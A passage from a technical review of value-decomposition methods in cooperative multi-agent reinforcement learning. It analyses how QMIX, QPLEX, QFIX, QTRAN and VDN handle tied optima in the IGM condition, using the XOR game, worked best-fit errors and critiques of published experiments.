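The proof relies on the equality reading, but published work uses two others as well:

| Reading | What it requires | XOR game |
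|---|---|---|
| Equality | The optimal joint actions are exactly the combinations of greedy actions | Violates it |
| Inclusion | Every combination of greedy actions is optimal, and other joint actions may be optimal too | Satisfies it |
| Unique optimum | There is one best joint action, made up of each agent's one greedy action | Falls outside it |

Baisero and colleagues make the equality reading explicit by writing the agents' side of the equation as a product of sets, explaining in a footnote that the best actions may not be unique. Wang and colleagues, who developed QPLEX, give the usual formula with a list of argmaxes, but they use the same reading in their proofs, where they expand the list into the set of all combinations of greedy actions.

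*Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the inclusion reading. It replaces the equals sign with ⊇, so the optimal set must contain the greedy combinations but can be larger. The third reading usually appears as an assumption within a proof, as in Son and colleagues' argument that QTRAN's conditions are necessary.

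The XOR game satisfies the inclusion reading. Let agent 1 have a utility of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and agent 2 the reverse. The only greedy combination is then (1, 2), which is optimal. The joint action (2, 1) is also optimal, but the inclusion reading doesn't require every optimal joint action to be greedy. The same construction works for any optimum of any one-round game, so every such game satisfies the inclusion reading, whatever its payoff table.

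Fu and colleagues' theorem concerns the equality reading, since they restrict their claim to methods that follow IGM "defined in Eq. (2)". The restriction matters because a method could satisfy IGM under the inclusion reading and represent the XOR game exactly.

The inclusion reading is also all that Q-learning needs. When the agents act, their greedy choices must form a best joint action, and in training, the value of that joint action must equal the maximum in the target. Inclusion guarantees both. The equality reading also requires the utilities to identify every optimum. That would help someone who wanted to list all the best joint actions, but neither acting nor training uses this information.

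Existing methods do not all satisfy the same reading. VDN satisfies equality because a sum reaches its maximum only when every term does. QPLEX and QFIX also satisfy it because their weights are strictly positive.

The original form of QMIX allows slopes of zero, so it guarantees only inclusion. Wang and colleagues state QMIX's condition with strictly positive slopes, which gives equality. Baisero and colleagues keep the original condition but still list QMIX among the methods that satisfy IGM, which they define as equality.

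If each person in the collision game has a utility of 1 for waiting and 0 for going, and the mixer returns the larger utility, the joint value is 1 unless both go, which is correct. This mixer never decreases as either utility rises, so it meets QMIX's condition if flat slopes are allowed. QPLEX can't represent the same values exactly, because its optimal set is always a product set. QMIX's condition therefore admits some functions that QPLEX can't represent, although the literature usually treats QPLEX as the more general method.

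### A gap in QPLEX's published constraints

Ties also cause the error in the advantage constraints that Wang and colleagues treated as equivalent to IGM. These constraints require the joint advantage and every agent's local advantage to be zero for an optimal joint action. For any other joint action, the joint advantage must be negative and each local advantage must be zero or negative.

Baisero and colleagues give a counterexample with two agents and the actions 0 and 1. Both agents are indifferent, so all local advantages are zero, and the joint advantage is

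$$A(a_1, a_2) = -(a_1 - a_2)^2$$

This is 0 if the actions match and −1 if they differ, so the example is the XOR game with one agent's actions relabelled and 1 subtracted from every payoff. The optimal joint actions are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their joint and local advantages are all zero, as the constraints require. For (0, 1) and (1, 0), the joint advantage is negative and the local advantages are zero, which the constraints also allow. But each agent's actions are all greedy, so the greedy combinations include (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are not optimal. The example therefore violates both the inclusion and equality readings.

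The published constraints require the local advantages to be zero whenever the joint advantage is, but they omit the converse. Wang and colleagues state in their proof that the constraints already encode the product structure of the optimal set, and this is the step that fails. The corrected version by Baisero and colleagues has a single condition:

$$A_i(h_i, a_i) = 0 \text{ for every agent } i \iff A(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = 0$$

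The left side holds for exactly the combinations of greedy actions, and the right side holds for exactly the optimal joint actions. So the two sets are equal exactly when the two sides hold for the same joint actions.

The QPLEX network meets this condition by construction. If both agents were indifferent between their actions, it would give all four joint actions the same value, which would satisfy IGM but fit the payoffs poorly.

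### How close each method can come

Fu and colleagues also trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to reproduce the XOR payoffs, with every joint action equally common in the data, and averaged the results over six random seeds. None of the methods reached zero error, as the theorem predicts, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the error is large or negligible. Fu and colleagues suggest that the learned values "can be arbitrary", but the game is small enough to calculate the best possible fit for each method.

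VDN cannot represent the XOR game's payoffs exactly. Its $Q_{tot}$ is a sum of per-agent values, so it always satisfies $Q_{tot}(1,1) + Q_{tot}(2,2) = Q_{tot}(1,2) + Q_{tot}(2,1)$, but the XOR payoffs make the left side 0 and the right side 2. The least-squares fit gives all four joint actions a value of 0.5, which is off by 0.5 each time, for a mean squared error of 0.25. Both agents are then indifferent between their actions, and if they break ties at random, they earn 0.5 on average.

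In the permutation game, the error can be small even when the fit is poor. With three agents, VDN's best fit assigns 0.22 to every joint action, and the mean squared error is 0.17. With four agents, it assigns 0.09 and the error drops to 0.08. The error shrinks because failures make up a larger share of the table, even though the estimate for each optimum moves further from its true value of 1.

QMIX can do better than VDN in the XOR game, but only if both agents have a strict preference. This gives four possible orderings of the utilities. Suppose agent 1 prefers action 1 and agent 2 prefers action 2. The mixer cannot decrease, so (1, 2) must have the highest value and (2, 1) the lowest, with (1, 1) and (2, 2) in between. The true values are 1, 1, 0 and 0 in that order, so (1, 2) can be exactly right, but (2, 1) ought to lie above the two joint actions that must not fall below it. The best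 the mixer can do is to give those three joint actions their average:

| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes action 1** | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 takes action 2** | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The squared errors are 0, 1/9, 1/9 and 4/9, which average 1/6. The team plays (1, 2) and earns 1. If the agents have the opposite preferences, the result is the same with the roles reversed.

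Now suppose both agents prefer action 1. The joint action (1, 1) must have the highest value, although it is worth 0. The best fit gives it the same value as the two true optima:

| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes action 1** | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **Agent 1 takes action 2** | 2/3 | 0 |

The squared errors are now 4/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 0, which again average 1/6. But the team plays (1, 1) and earns nothing. The same happens if both agents prefer action 2. So QMIX has four fits with the same training loss, of which two solve the game and two fail every time.

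If one agent values all its actions equally, the mixer's output depends only on which action the other agent takes. Each of those actions succeeds against half of the partner's actions, so the best estimate is 0.5 everywhere, and QMIX does no better than VDN.

QPLEX and QFIX can get much closer. In QFIX's formula, let b = 1, give agent 1 an advantage of 0 for action 1 and −1 for action 2, and give agent 2 an advantage of −1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. With f as the sum of the advantages and w as the weight for each joint action, the values are:

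| Joint action | Sum of advantages | Weight w | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | any | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | −2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1 |

The mean squared error is 0.0001. A smaller weight for (2, 1) reduces the error further, but only a weight of zero would remove it, and the method requires strictly positive weights. QPLEX gives the same values if both agents have a weight of 0.01 at (2, 1).

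If both agents prefer the same action, the extra flexibility doesn't help. As with QMIX, the joint action (1, 1), worth 0, must have the highest value, and the error cannot fall below 1/6. The table below lists the lowest error that each method can reach, or approach arbitrarily closely, for each pattern of preferences. The rewards are calculated assuming that an indifferent agent chooses at random.

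| The agents' preferences | Average reward | VDN | QMIX | QPLEX and QFIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They prefer different actions | 1 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0 |
| They prefer the same action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Only one has a preference | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Neither has a preference | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For QPLEX and QFIX, the lowest errors occur only where the team plays well, whereas QMIX's best fits include some where the team fails. This difference matters more than the exact size of the errors, and it limits what the experiment by Fu and colleagues can show. They attribute the failure to "the limited representation power" of the methods. This fully explains the failure of VDN and QMIX, whose errors could not fall below 0.25 and 0.167 however long they trained, but for QPLEX it only rules out an error of exactly zero. If QPLEX settles at a noticeable error, the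 training process must be the cause.

In longer tasks, a poor estimate of the maximum also distorts earlier decisions. For example, agent 1 might first choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and playing the XOR game, with no discounting. VDN's best fit gives the game a value of 0.5, so agent 1 takes the 0.6 and the team gives up a possible reward of 1. With QMIX, if both agents prefer the same action, the game's estimated value is 2/3, so agent 1 chooses to play it and the team earns nothing.

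### Breaking the tie

Suppose the payoff at (1, 2) is 1.01 instead of 1. The game then has a unique optimum and satisfies IGM under every reading, so the theorem of Fu and colleagues no longer applies. QPLEX and QFIX can represent the payoffs exactly. At (2, 1), the learned value must be 0.01 below the maximum, so a weight of 0.005 is enough.

The change barely helps QMIX. If agent 1 prefers action 1 and agent 2 prefers action 2, the best fit gives (1, 2) its new value of 1.01 and leaves the other three joint actions at 1/3, so the error is still 1/6. If both agents prefer action 1, the lowest possible error rises slightly, from 0.1667 to 0.1684. The solutions that fail every time now have a slightly higher error than the best one, but the difference is hardly large enough to separate them by loss.

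QMIX therefore fails in the XOR game because agent 1's better action depends on what agent 2 does, as in the game that Son and colleagues used. A monotonic mixer can't represent that dependence, whether or not the payoffs tie. For QPLEX and QFIX, the tie is the only obstacle. In any one-round game, adding a tiny bonus to the payoff of one optimal joint action makes the payoffs representable, so these methods can approximate every payoff table arbitrarily closely.

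### Is QPLEX complete?

Whether a claim by Ye and colleagues is correct also depends on the strictly positive weights. They assume that every agent sees the full state, and they define value decomposition more broadly than other work does. Under their definition, a method needs only a joint value and one local value function per agent that together satisfy the inclusion reading. It doesn't have to compute the joint value from the local ones.

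Ye and colleagues call a method complete if it can represent any joint value whatsoever. They call it IGM-complete if, in addition, one can pick any of the tied optima in each state and find parameters that satisfy two conditions:

- The joint value matches the target exactly.
- Each agent has a single greedy action, namely its part of the chosen optimum.

This is incompatible with Baisero and colleagues' definition of IGM-completeness, which uses the equality reading. In the XOR game, a method that is IGM-complete in the sense of Ye and colleagues must represent both optima at full value while each agent has only one greedy action, which the equality reading does not allow.

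In a footnote, Ye and colleagues state that QPLEX meets their definition. To test this, take the XOR payoffs and choose (1, 2) as the optimum. Agent 1's advantage for action 2 and agent 2's advantage for action 1 must then both be negative, because each agent may have only one greedy action. Since QPLEX's maximum is 1, the value of the other optimum is

$$Q_{tot}(2,1) = 1 + \lambda_1 A_1(2) + \lambda_2 A_2(1) < 1$$

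for any positive weights. QPLEX cannot give (2, 1) its true value of 1, so the footnote is wrong as it stands. It would be right for payoffs with a single best joint action, or if "represent" meant "approximate as closely as one likes".

Wang and colleagues exclude weights of zero, which they describe as "non-interesting points" for optimisation. Their implementation adds $10^{-10}$ to the weights to keep them above zero. With advantages of −1 and the smallest possible weights, the value of (2, 1) would be about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ too low. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, rounding removes this gap, because the next number below 1 is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ away.

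The error does matter for theory. Ye and colleagues prove that gradient descent can get stuck at bad solutions, which in their proof are joint values where a poor joint action ties with better ones. QMIX's fit with three values of 2/3 is one example. QPLEX can approach such a solution but never reach it while each agent has a single greedy action, so the proof does not apply directly to QPLEX. QPLEX could still make very slow progress near such a solution.

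If QFIX allowed weights of zero, its formula could reproduce any one-round payoff table exactly, including tables with tied optima. The construction picks any one optimum and gives each agent an advantage of 0 for its part in it and −1 for every other action. Dividing each joint advantage by the sum of the local advantages then gives a weight of zero for the other optima and a positive weight for non-optimal joint actions. In the XOR game, the weight at (2, 1) is 0. The greedy joint action is still optimal because nonnegative weights cannot raise any joint value above b. Such a method would satisfy only the inclusion reading, but it would be complete in both senses that Ye and colleagues define.

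### QTRAN and the cost of getting every value right

QTRAN's unconstrained network can represent the XOR payoffs. The problem comes from QTRAN's two conditions on the sum of the local utilities plus the correction V. This total must equal the joint value at the greedy joint action and be at least the joint value at every other joint action.

Suppose the greedy joint action is (1, 2). The two conditions then give

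$$Q_1(1) + Q_2(2) + V = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_1(2) + Q_2(1) + V \ge 1$$

Subtracting the equation on the left from the inequality on the right and rearranging gives

$$\bigl[Q_1(1) - Q_1(2)\bigr] + \bigl[Q_2(2) - Q_2(1)\bigr] \le 0$$

Neither bracket can be negative, because action 1 is greedy for agent 1 and action 2 is greedy for agent 2. Both must therefore be zero, so both agents are indifferent between their actions. By symmetry, the same is true if the greedy joint action is (2, 1).

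The proof by Son and colleagues that QTRAN's greedy joint action is optimal still holds, but only for the joint action that the algorithm treats as greedy. When utilities are tied, the tie-breaking rule determines which one that is. If the agents choose at random, they earn 0.5 on average. If each takes the first action on its list, both take action 1 and earn nothing, and QTRAN's conditions fail. The equality requires the sum of the utilities plus V to be 0 at (1, 1), and the inequality requires it to be at least 1 at (1, 2), but switching agent 2 away from its greedy action cannot raise the sum.

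In practice, QTRAN penalises violations instead of ruling them out. If each agent prefers its part of (1, 2) by 0.1, the sum at (2, 1) is 0.2 too low, so the squared penalty is 0.04. With a preference of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.0004. Agents can therefore still slightly prefer the right actions after training, but the loss pushes them towards complete indifference, the only point where the penalty is zero. The stricter variant, QTRAN-alt, forces the same ties because its condition implies the original inequality.

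The argument extends to any number of agents. At every optimum, the sum of the utilities must be at least as high as at the greedy joint action, so each agent's action in every optimum must be greedy. This requirement is harmless in the penalty game at k = 10, where a and c may be tied anyway. In the permutation game, every action belongs to some optimum, so each agent must be indifferent among all n of its actions. Four agents who break these ties at random succeed only 9 per cent of the time, even if QTRAN has learned the value of every joint action perfectly.

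## What agents learn when the values do not fit

Learned values that are wrong can still lead agents to choose good actions, but values that fit the payoffs equally closely can lead to bad ones. In the XOR game, for example, all of QMIX's best fits have the same squared error, but the team earns 1 with some of them and 0 with the others.

### Which errors do harm

Acting and training use only the highest joint value. Errors in the values of other joint actions therefore have no direct effect if the greedy joint action is optimal, its value is correct and no other value exceeds it.

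To see what happens over many steps, suppose the team plays the XOR game again and again with γ = 0.9. A team that always succeeds has a return of 10. If all joint actions are equally common in the data, the best fits from the one-round game lead to these results:

| Method and preferences | Estimated return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, no preferences | 5 | 5 |
| QMIX, agents prefer different actions | 10 | 10 |
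| QMIX, agents prefer the same action | 6.7 | 0 |
| QPLEX or QFIX, agents prefer different actions | 10 | 10 |

Each error in the maximum carries over into the next target, so VDN's error of 0.5 per round grows to 5. In the second row, QMIX undervalues (2, 1) in every round, but that error never affects a target.

Errors away from the maximum can still do harm indirectly. VDN and QMIX cannot fit the values of all joint actions at once, so fitting one may make the value of another less accurate. Each joint action's weight in the fit depends on how often it occurs in the training data.

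### The XOR game with two kinds of data

Fu and colleagues first trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on the XOR game with uniform data, and none of them reached zero error. They then repeated the training with epsilon-greedy data, where the agents mostly play their current greedy actions. All three methods found a solution, giving one of the two optimal joint actions a value close to 1.

The errors of VDN and QMIX nevertheless grew during this training. The best fits show why. Suppose that the greedy joint action is (1, 2) and that each agent takes a random action with probability 0.1. Half of those random actions happen to be greedy, so each agent plays its greedy action 95 per cent of the time. Weighting the squared errors accordingly gives these fits:

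| Joint action | True value | VDN, uniform | VDN, epsilon-greedy | QMIX, uniform | QMIX, epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.333 | 0.026 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.805 | 0.333 | 0.026 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.167 | 0.24 |

The last row counts all four joint actions equally. VDN's error more than triples because its value for the unused optimum is badly wrong, but the agents now play the other optimum and value it almost correctly. The size of the error is therefore a poor measure of how well the agents play.

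Epsilon-greedy data can also help agents that start with the same preference. If both prefer action 1, VDN's best fit to their data gives (1, 1) a value of only 0.005, so both have reason to switch to action 2. They would fail again if they switched simultaneously, but the utilities in this experiment were separate trainable numbers, and with small, noisy updates one agent is likely to switch first. The team then plays an optimal joint action, and the new data strengthen that choice.

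QPLEX's error kept falling without reaching zero, which Fu and colleagues regard as confirmation of their theorem. The result is consistent with the theorem, but slow learning would look much the same. At the exploration rate above, both agents deviate from (1, 2) in only one round in 400, so QPLEX rarely gets data on the other optimum.

### The Bridge game

Results were much worse in the Bridge game, where two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions. Each agent observes its own position, its goal and its teammate's position, and can stay still or move in one of four directions.

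Fu and colleagues trained each method with three seeds. The best possible return was −0.48. QMIX scored −1.18 with a spread of 0.70, and QPLEX scored −1.48 with a spread of 1.30. Separate policies trained by policy gradient consistently reached the optimum. Fu and colleagues attribute the failure of the Q-learning methods to their "fundamental representation limitation".

Three runs are too few to rank QMIX and QPLEX. If the figures are means and standard deviations, one QPLEX run must have failed badly, with a return of about −3 or lower, because no run can beat the optimum and the spread is so large. The other two must then have averaged between −0.55 and −0.75, fairly close to the optimum. That looks more like sensitivity to the starting point than a limit that affects every run equally.

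A second difficulty is that Fu and colleagues made the observations symmetric, so agents at opposite ends of the bridge receive the same input. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents with one shared network cannot learn different policies, and that researchers avoid this by adding a signal that identifies each agent. Without such a signal, two agents in mirrored positions would both enter the bridge or both wait with any mixer, so the failure would not be evidence against IGM.

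Fu and colleagues describe adding agent identities for one of their policy-gradient methods but do not say whether they also did so for QMIX and QPLEX. They may well have, since this is common practice. Ye and colleagues cite the original QMIX paper when they add identities to their own networks, and the QMIX implementation in the CleanMARL software library has an `agent_ids` setting that is on by default.

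Even if the agents had identities, the XOR result is evidence against attributing the bad runs to representational limits alone, because all three methods found an optimum there despite the theorem. QPLEX can also approximate tied optima arbitrarily closely when the agents see the full state, which they do in Bridge except that a teammate is masked once it reaches its goal. Poor exploration, unstable training or an unlucky start could each have caused the bad runs.

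A more informative experiment would give the Q-learning agents separate networks and run many more seeds. It could also penalise one agent slightly more for waiting, so that only one order of crossing is optimal. If QPLEX still failed, the exact tie could not be the cause.

No independent replication of the Bridge comparison seems to exist. The official code, garrett4wade's *revisiting_marl*, includes instructions for the XOR experiment and for one policy-gradient method on Bridge, but not for QMIX or QPLEX on Bridge. Such gaps are not unusual in the field. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* lists differences between implementations, inconsistent baselines and weak statistics among the problems that affect published results.

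### How a flexible method can get stuck

Ye and colleagues prove that gradient descent, which improves a network through many small steps, can get stuck at a bad joint action even if a more flexible mixer lets the method represent every payoff table. Their main proof concerns methods that are IGM-complete in their sense, meaning that the method can represent any table exactly while each agent strictly prefers its part of whichever optimal joint action is chosen.

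The proof begins with a one-round game in which all payoffs differ. Let $\mathbf{a}^*$ be any joint action, however low its payoff. The value tables in which $\mathbf{a}^*$ has the highest value, alone or tied, form a convex set, because averaging two of them gives another. Since the squared error is strictly convex, exactly one table in the set fits the payoffs best.

Suppose the network represents this table and each agent strictly prefers its part of $\mathbf{a}^*$. A small enough change in the parameters cannot reverse a strict preference, so $\mathbf{a}^*$ remains greedy and, by IGM, still has the highest joint value. Every table that the network can reach with such a change therefore belongs to the same set, and none fits better. The network is at a local minimum, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent stops.

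Each joint action has its own best fit, so a game with $n$ agents and $k$ actions per agent has at least $k^n$ of these minima. Only the minimum for the optimal joint action reproduces the true payoffs. Ye and colleagues prove a weaker result for methods that can represent every joint value but don't necessarily allow a free choice among tied optima. They show that each of these methods fails on a game constructed for it, whereas all IGM-complete methods fail on the same game.

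This problem can arise even when the optimal joint action is unique, as it is in the main proof. The ties appear in the learned values instead, because the best fit often gives a poor joint action the same value as better ones.

The theorem also doesn't show how often training gets stuck. The bad starting points in the proof are the local minima themselves, and a random start will almost never land exactly on one. For policy-gradient methods, Ye and colleagues prove that a whole region of starting points leads to a bad policy. They note in that proof that starting near a local minimum does not in general guarantee convergence to it.

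The XOR game shows how QPLEX could get stuck. If both agents start out preferring action 1 and the data are uniform, the best fit gives (1, 1) and the two optima a value of about 2/3. Training pushes the value of (1, 1) down in proportion to its error of 2/3 and pushes the values of the two optima up in proportion to their errors of 1/3 each. These pushes cancel because all three values depend on the same maximum.

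QPLEX's strictly positive weights keep the value of (1, 2) slightly below that of (1, 1). Training can narrow this gap by reducing agent 2's weight or its preference for action 1. Reducing the weight brings QPLEX closer to the bad fit and also weakens the signal that reaches agent 2's utilities. If the preference instead shrinks until it reverses, (1, 2) becomes the greedy joint action and the team leaves the bad fit. The outcome depends on the starting values and the details of training.

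This could also affect the interpretation of the uniform-data experiment by Fu and colleagues. If the initial preferences are random, both agents prefer the same action in about half of the runs. The average over six seeds could therefore combine runs with almost no error and runs whose error stays near 1/6.

Ye and colleagues describe QPLEX getting stuck in a similar game:

| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
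|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes action 1** | −20 | 10 |
| **Agent 1 takes action 2** | 10 | 9 |

QPLEX is expected to prefer (2, 2) at first. This is plausible because, with a partner acting at random, action 2 earns 9.5 on average and action 1 earns −5. The learned values then fluctuate around 29/3, the average of 10, 10 and 9, for (2, 2) and slightly less for the two optimal joint actions, so the team chooses (2, 2) and earns 9 instead of 10.

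In the Climb Game, neither agent could improve on the final joint action (B, B) by switching alone. In this game, either agent could raise the reward from 9 to 10 that way, but the learned values don't reflect this. The agents could still get stuck at (2, 2) if the optima were not tied. If one optimum had a reward of 10.3, for example, the best fit that prefers (2, 2) would give all three joint actions a value of about 9.8.

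QPLEX blocks part of the gradient during training. Ye and colleagues think this can help it leave such points, but they regard it as an engineering trick without a guarantee and give the game above as a counterexample.

### Ten games at once

Ye and colleagues tested several methods on a set of ten one-round games, each with two agents and five actions per agent. Every episode uses one of the games, chosen at random, and both agents know which one. The best payoff in each game is 10, so a team that solves all ten has a total score of 100.

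Five of the games are hand-designed to contain poor joint actions that neither agent can improve on alone, and the other five have random payoffs. Joint actions that neither agent can improve on alone are common even in random games. Each cell in a random five-by-five table has a one-in-nine chance of being the highest in both its row and its column, so the table contains 25/9, or about 2.8, such cells on average.

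Three of the handmade games have tied optima. In one of them, the team gets 10 if both agents choose odd-numbered actions or both choose even-numbered ones, and −10 otherwise. This is a larger version of the XOR pattern, with 13 optimal joint actions. The other two each have five optimal joint actions along a diagonal, with payoffs of −20 on one side and slightly less than 10 on the other. An agent that aims for an optimum and misjudges its partner's choice can therefore lose 30 points, while a more cautious action sacrifices little.

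VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX and two policy-gradient methods all failed to solve the ten games together. Ye and colleagues' method, which trains the agents to choose in sequence, solved them all. The results are averages over three seeds.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failures of VDN and QMIX to limited representation, QPLEX's to local minima, and QTRAN's to a loss function that changes abruptly. These explanations fit the theory, but the experiment doesn't test them separately. The learning curves combine all ten games, so they don't show whether a method lost points on tied optima, on penalties, or on both. The same network also has to handle every game, which may itself cause difficulties.

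### What repeated updates can guarantee

Q-learning repeatedly computes targets from its current values and fits new values to them. In *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2021), Wang, Ren and colleagues study an idealised form of this process, called fitted Q-iteration, in which each fit is the best possible. They also assume that every agent can infer the full state from its latest observation, because no algorithm can offer strong guarantees for general Dec-POMDPs.

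For a plain sum like VDN's, they derive the best fit exactly, provided that the agents explore independently and every joint action can occur. If all agents see state s and y is the target, agent i's new utility is

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid s, a_i] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid s] + w_i(s)$$

The first term is the average target when agent i takes action $a_i$, and the second subtracts a share of the overall average. The last term shifts all of an agent's utilities by the same amount and sums to zero across the team. So an agent gets credit for how much better its action does than average, given how its teammates behaved in the data.

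Wang and colleagues show that this rule can make the values grow without limit. In their example, two agents each choose action 1 or 2. If both choose 1, the team gets a reward of 1 and plays again. If they choose differently, it gets 0 and plays again. If both choose 2, it gets 0 and moves to a state with no further rewards. With uniform data and V as the current estimate of the best return, the next estimate is

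$$V_{new} = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{5}{4}\,\gamma V$$

The estimate diverges if γ is above 4/5, the threshold Wang and colleagues report. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 10, but an estimate that starts there rises to 12 and then 14.25. VDN's values also diverged when they ran it on this task.

The agents still prefer action 1 throughout, which is the right choice in this state. The harm would appear in a larger task, where an earlier choice might depend on this state's value relative to another's. The game has a unique optimum, so tied optima do not cause the divergence either.

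With epsilon-greedy data in which each agent takes its greedy action 95 per cent of the time, the same calculation instead settles at an estimate of 10.2. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if there is little enough exploration, at least one stable set of values leads to an optimal policy. Other stable sets may lead to worse policies, so the starting point can still determine the outcome.

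Their result for IGM-complete methods is stronger. Fitted Q-iteration converges to the optimal values from any starting point and with any data in which every joint action can occur. The proof requires the method to fit each new set of targets with zero error, so that the usual convergence argument for Q-learning applies.

Wang and colleagues write IGM with an equals sign and do not mention ties when they state the theorem. Under the equality reading, the tied optima in the XOR payoffs prevent an IGM-complete method from fitting them exactly. There is no best fit either, because a smaller error is always possible. The theorem is therefore false under this reading, but it holds under the inclusion reading, which allows an exact fit.

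For QPLEX, the practical difference could be tiny. If the error in each round is at most δ, the final error in the values is at most δ/(1 − γ), and δ can be arbitrarily small.

The theorem is compatible with the finding that gradient descent gets stuck, because Wang and colleagues assume that each round finds the best fit, while Ye and colleagues ask whether gradient descent can find it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out exploration and gradient-based optimisation.

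They also compared VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX on nine StarCraft maps, using fixed datasets that a VDN team had generated while learning. They added the full state to each agent's observations to match the theory. QTRAN and QPLEX learned well from these datasets, but VDN did poorly. This supports the prediction that simply summing the agents' values makes learning more sensitive to the training data, though the experiment does not isolate the effect of ties.

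### Errors from what agents cannot see

Hong, Jin and Tang (2022), in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a decomposition "lossy" if, in some state, the agents' greedy actions do not match the best joint action. They attribute this mismatch to limited observation, as in the example of the light and the buttons, rather than to tied optima.

They argue that the resulting errors add up because each target contains the next estimate. If $e_{dec}$ is the error from the decomposition at each step and $e_{other}$ covers all other errors, the total error at step t is

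$$\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,\bigl[e_{dec}(i) + e_{other}(i)\bigr]$$

where T is the final step. With γ = 0.99, a constant error of 0.01 per step can grow to almost 1 in a long task. Errors with opposite signs can cancel, so this growth is possible but not inevitable.

To remedy this, Hong and colleagues train two teams. A team of "experts" that see the full state learns with an ordinary IGM mixer, and a team of "learners" with only local observations imitates the experts. The imitation method is DAgger, in which the learners act and the experts supply the right action for each situation the learners reach. The error from limited observation no longer enters the experts' targets, so $e_{dec}$ counts only once in the formula.

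They tested this on six StarCraft maps with the agents' sight range set to zero, so that each agent knew only its own attributes and available actions. The average win rates, in per cent, rose for all three methods, including DMIX, which learns a distribution of returns instead of a single average:

| Method | Without imitation | With imitation |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 47.8 | 68.9 |
| QPLEX | 41.0 | 63.1 |
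| DMIX | 50.4 | 67.0 |

The gains varied widely. On one map QMIX's win rate rose from 1.9 to 43.9 per cent, but on another it already won 98.3 per cent of battles and had little room to improve. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit shrinks as the agents see more.

Even when the error is kept out of the targets, the learners can still choose wrongly because they act on limited information at every step. The losses from these mistakes can add up even if the experts' values are accurate.

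Imitation does not remove the difficulty with tied optima either. The experts still use an IGM mixer, so any error caused by a tie remains in their targets, as part of $e_{other}$. Imitation can also create a new conflict. Hong and colleagues show that a learner's ideal score for an action is the share of matching situations in which the expert takes it. Suppose the team faces the XOR game in two equally common states that look identical to the learners, and the experts play (1, 2) in one and (2, 1) in the other. Both choices are optimal, but each learner scores both of its actions 0.5 and has no basis for choosing between them. Always playing (1, 2) would have been optimal in both states.

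## Removing or loosening the constraint on the mixer

QMIX's monotonic mixer and QPLEX's positive weights ensure that greedy local choices agree with the learned joint value, but they also rule out an exact fit to the XOR game. Some methods therefore remove the constraint, while others keep it and change how heavily the training loss weights different errors.

### An unconstrained mixer in the XOR game

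Suppose both agents have a utility of 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. Writing $q_i$ for the utility of agent i's chosen action, let the mixer be

$$Q_{tot} = (q_1 - q_2)^2$$

The joint value is then 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match, so all four payoffs are exactly right. But each agent's greedy action is 2, so the team plays (2, 2) and earns 0.

Swapping agent 2's utilities and using the mixer $1-(q_1-q_2)^2$ instead gives an equally exact fit, but the agents now play (2, 1) and earn 1. The training loss compares only the joint values with the payoffs, so it is zero for both fits and does not favor the second.

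More generally, flipping the sign of one agent's utilities swaps its best and worst actions, but an unconstrained mixer can compensate and keep the joint values the same. Suppose the data are uniform, and the utilities and mixing weights start at random values that are as likely to be negative as positive. Each successful run then has an equally likely counterpart, with one agent's utilities flipped in sign, that fails. Half of the runs that fit the XOR payoffs would therefore still receive zero reward.

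The constraint also affects how training corrects an overvalued joint action. In QMIX, training can lower the utilities of the actions involved, which makes the agents more likely to switch. With an unconstrained mixer, the joint value may decrease as an agent's utility increases, in which case training raises the utility of that agent's action instead.

The targets are also wrong. In the first fit, the greedy joint action has a value of 0 although the maximum is 1, so an algorithm that uses the agents' greedy actions to find the maximum gets 0. Searching every joint action would give the correct value, but decomposition was meant to avoid the computation this requires.

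### Exploration as a substitute for the constraint

*Beyond Monotonicity* proposes non-monotonic QMIX, a version of QMIX whose mixing weights may be negative. Its central claim is that agents that act greedily most of the time will end up satisfying IGM anyway.

The analysis covers one-round games with payoffs $y(\mathbf{a})$. With uniform data, it reaches the same conclusion as the XOR example: infinitely many fits are perfect, and some violate IGM. Near-greedy agents, however, collect different data as their utilities change. To describe this smoothly, the analysis replaces epsilon-greedy exploration with softmax policies, which choose an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i(a_i)/\tau}$. At a low temperature τ the agents nearly always act greedily. The loss is

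$$L_\tau(\mathbf{q}) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu_\tau(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{q})\,\bigl(y(\mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a}; \mathbf{q})\bigr)^2$$

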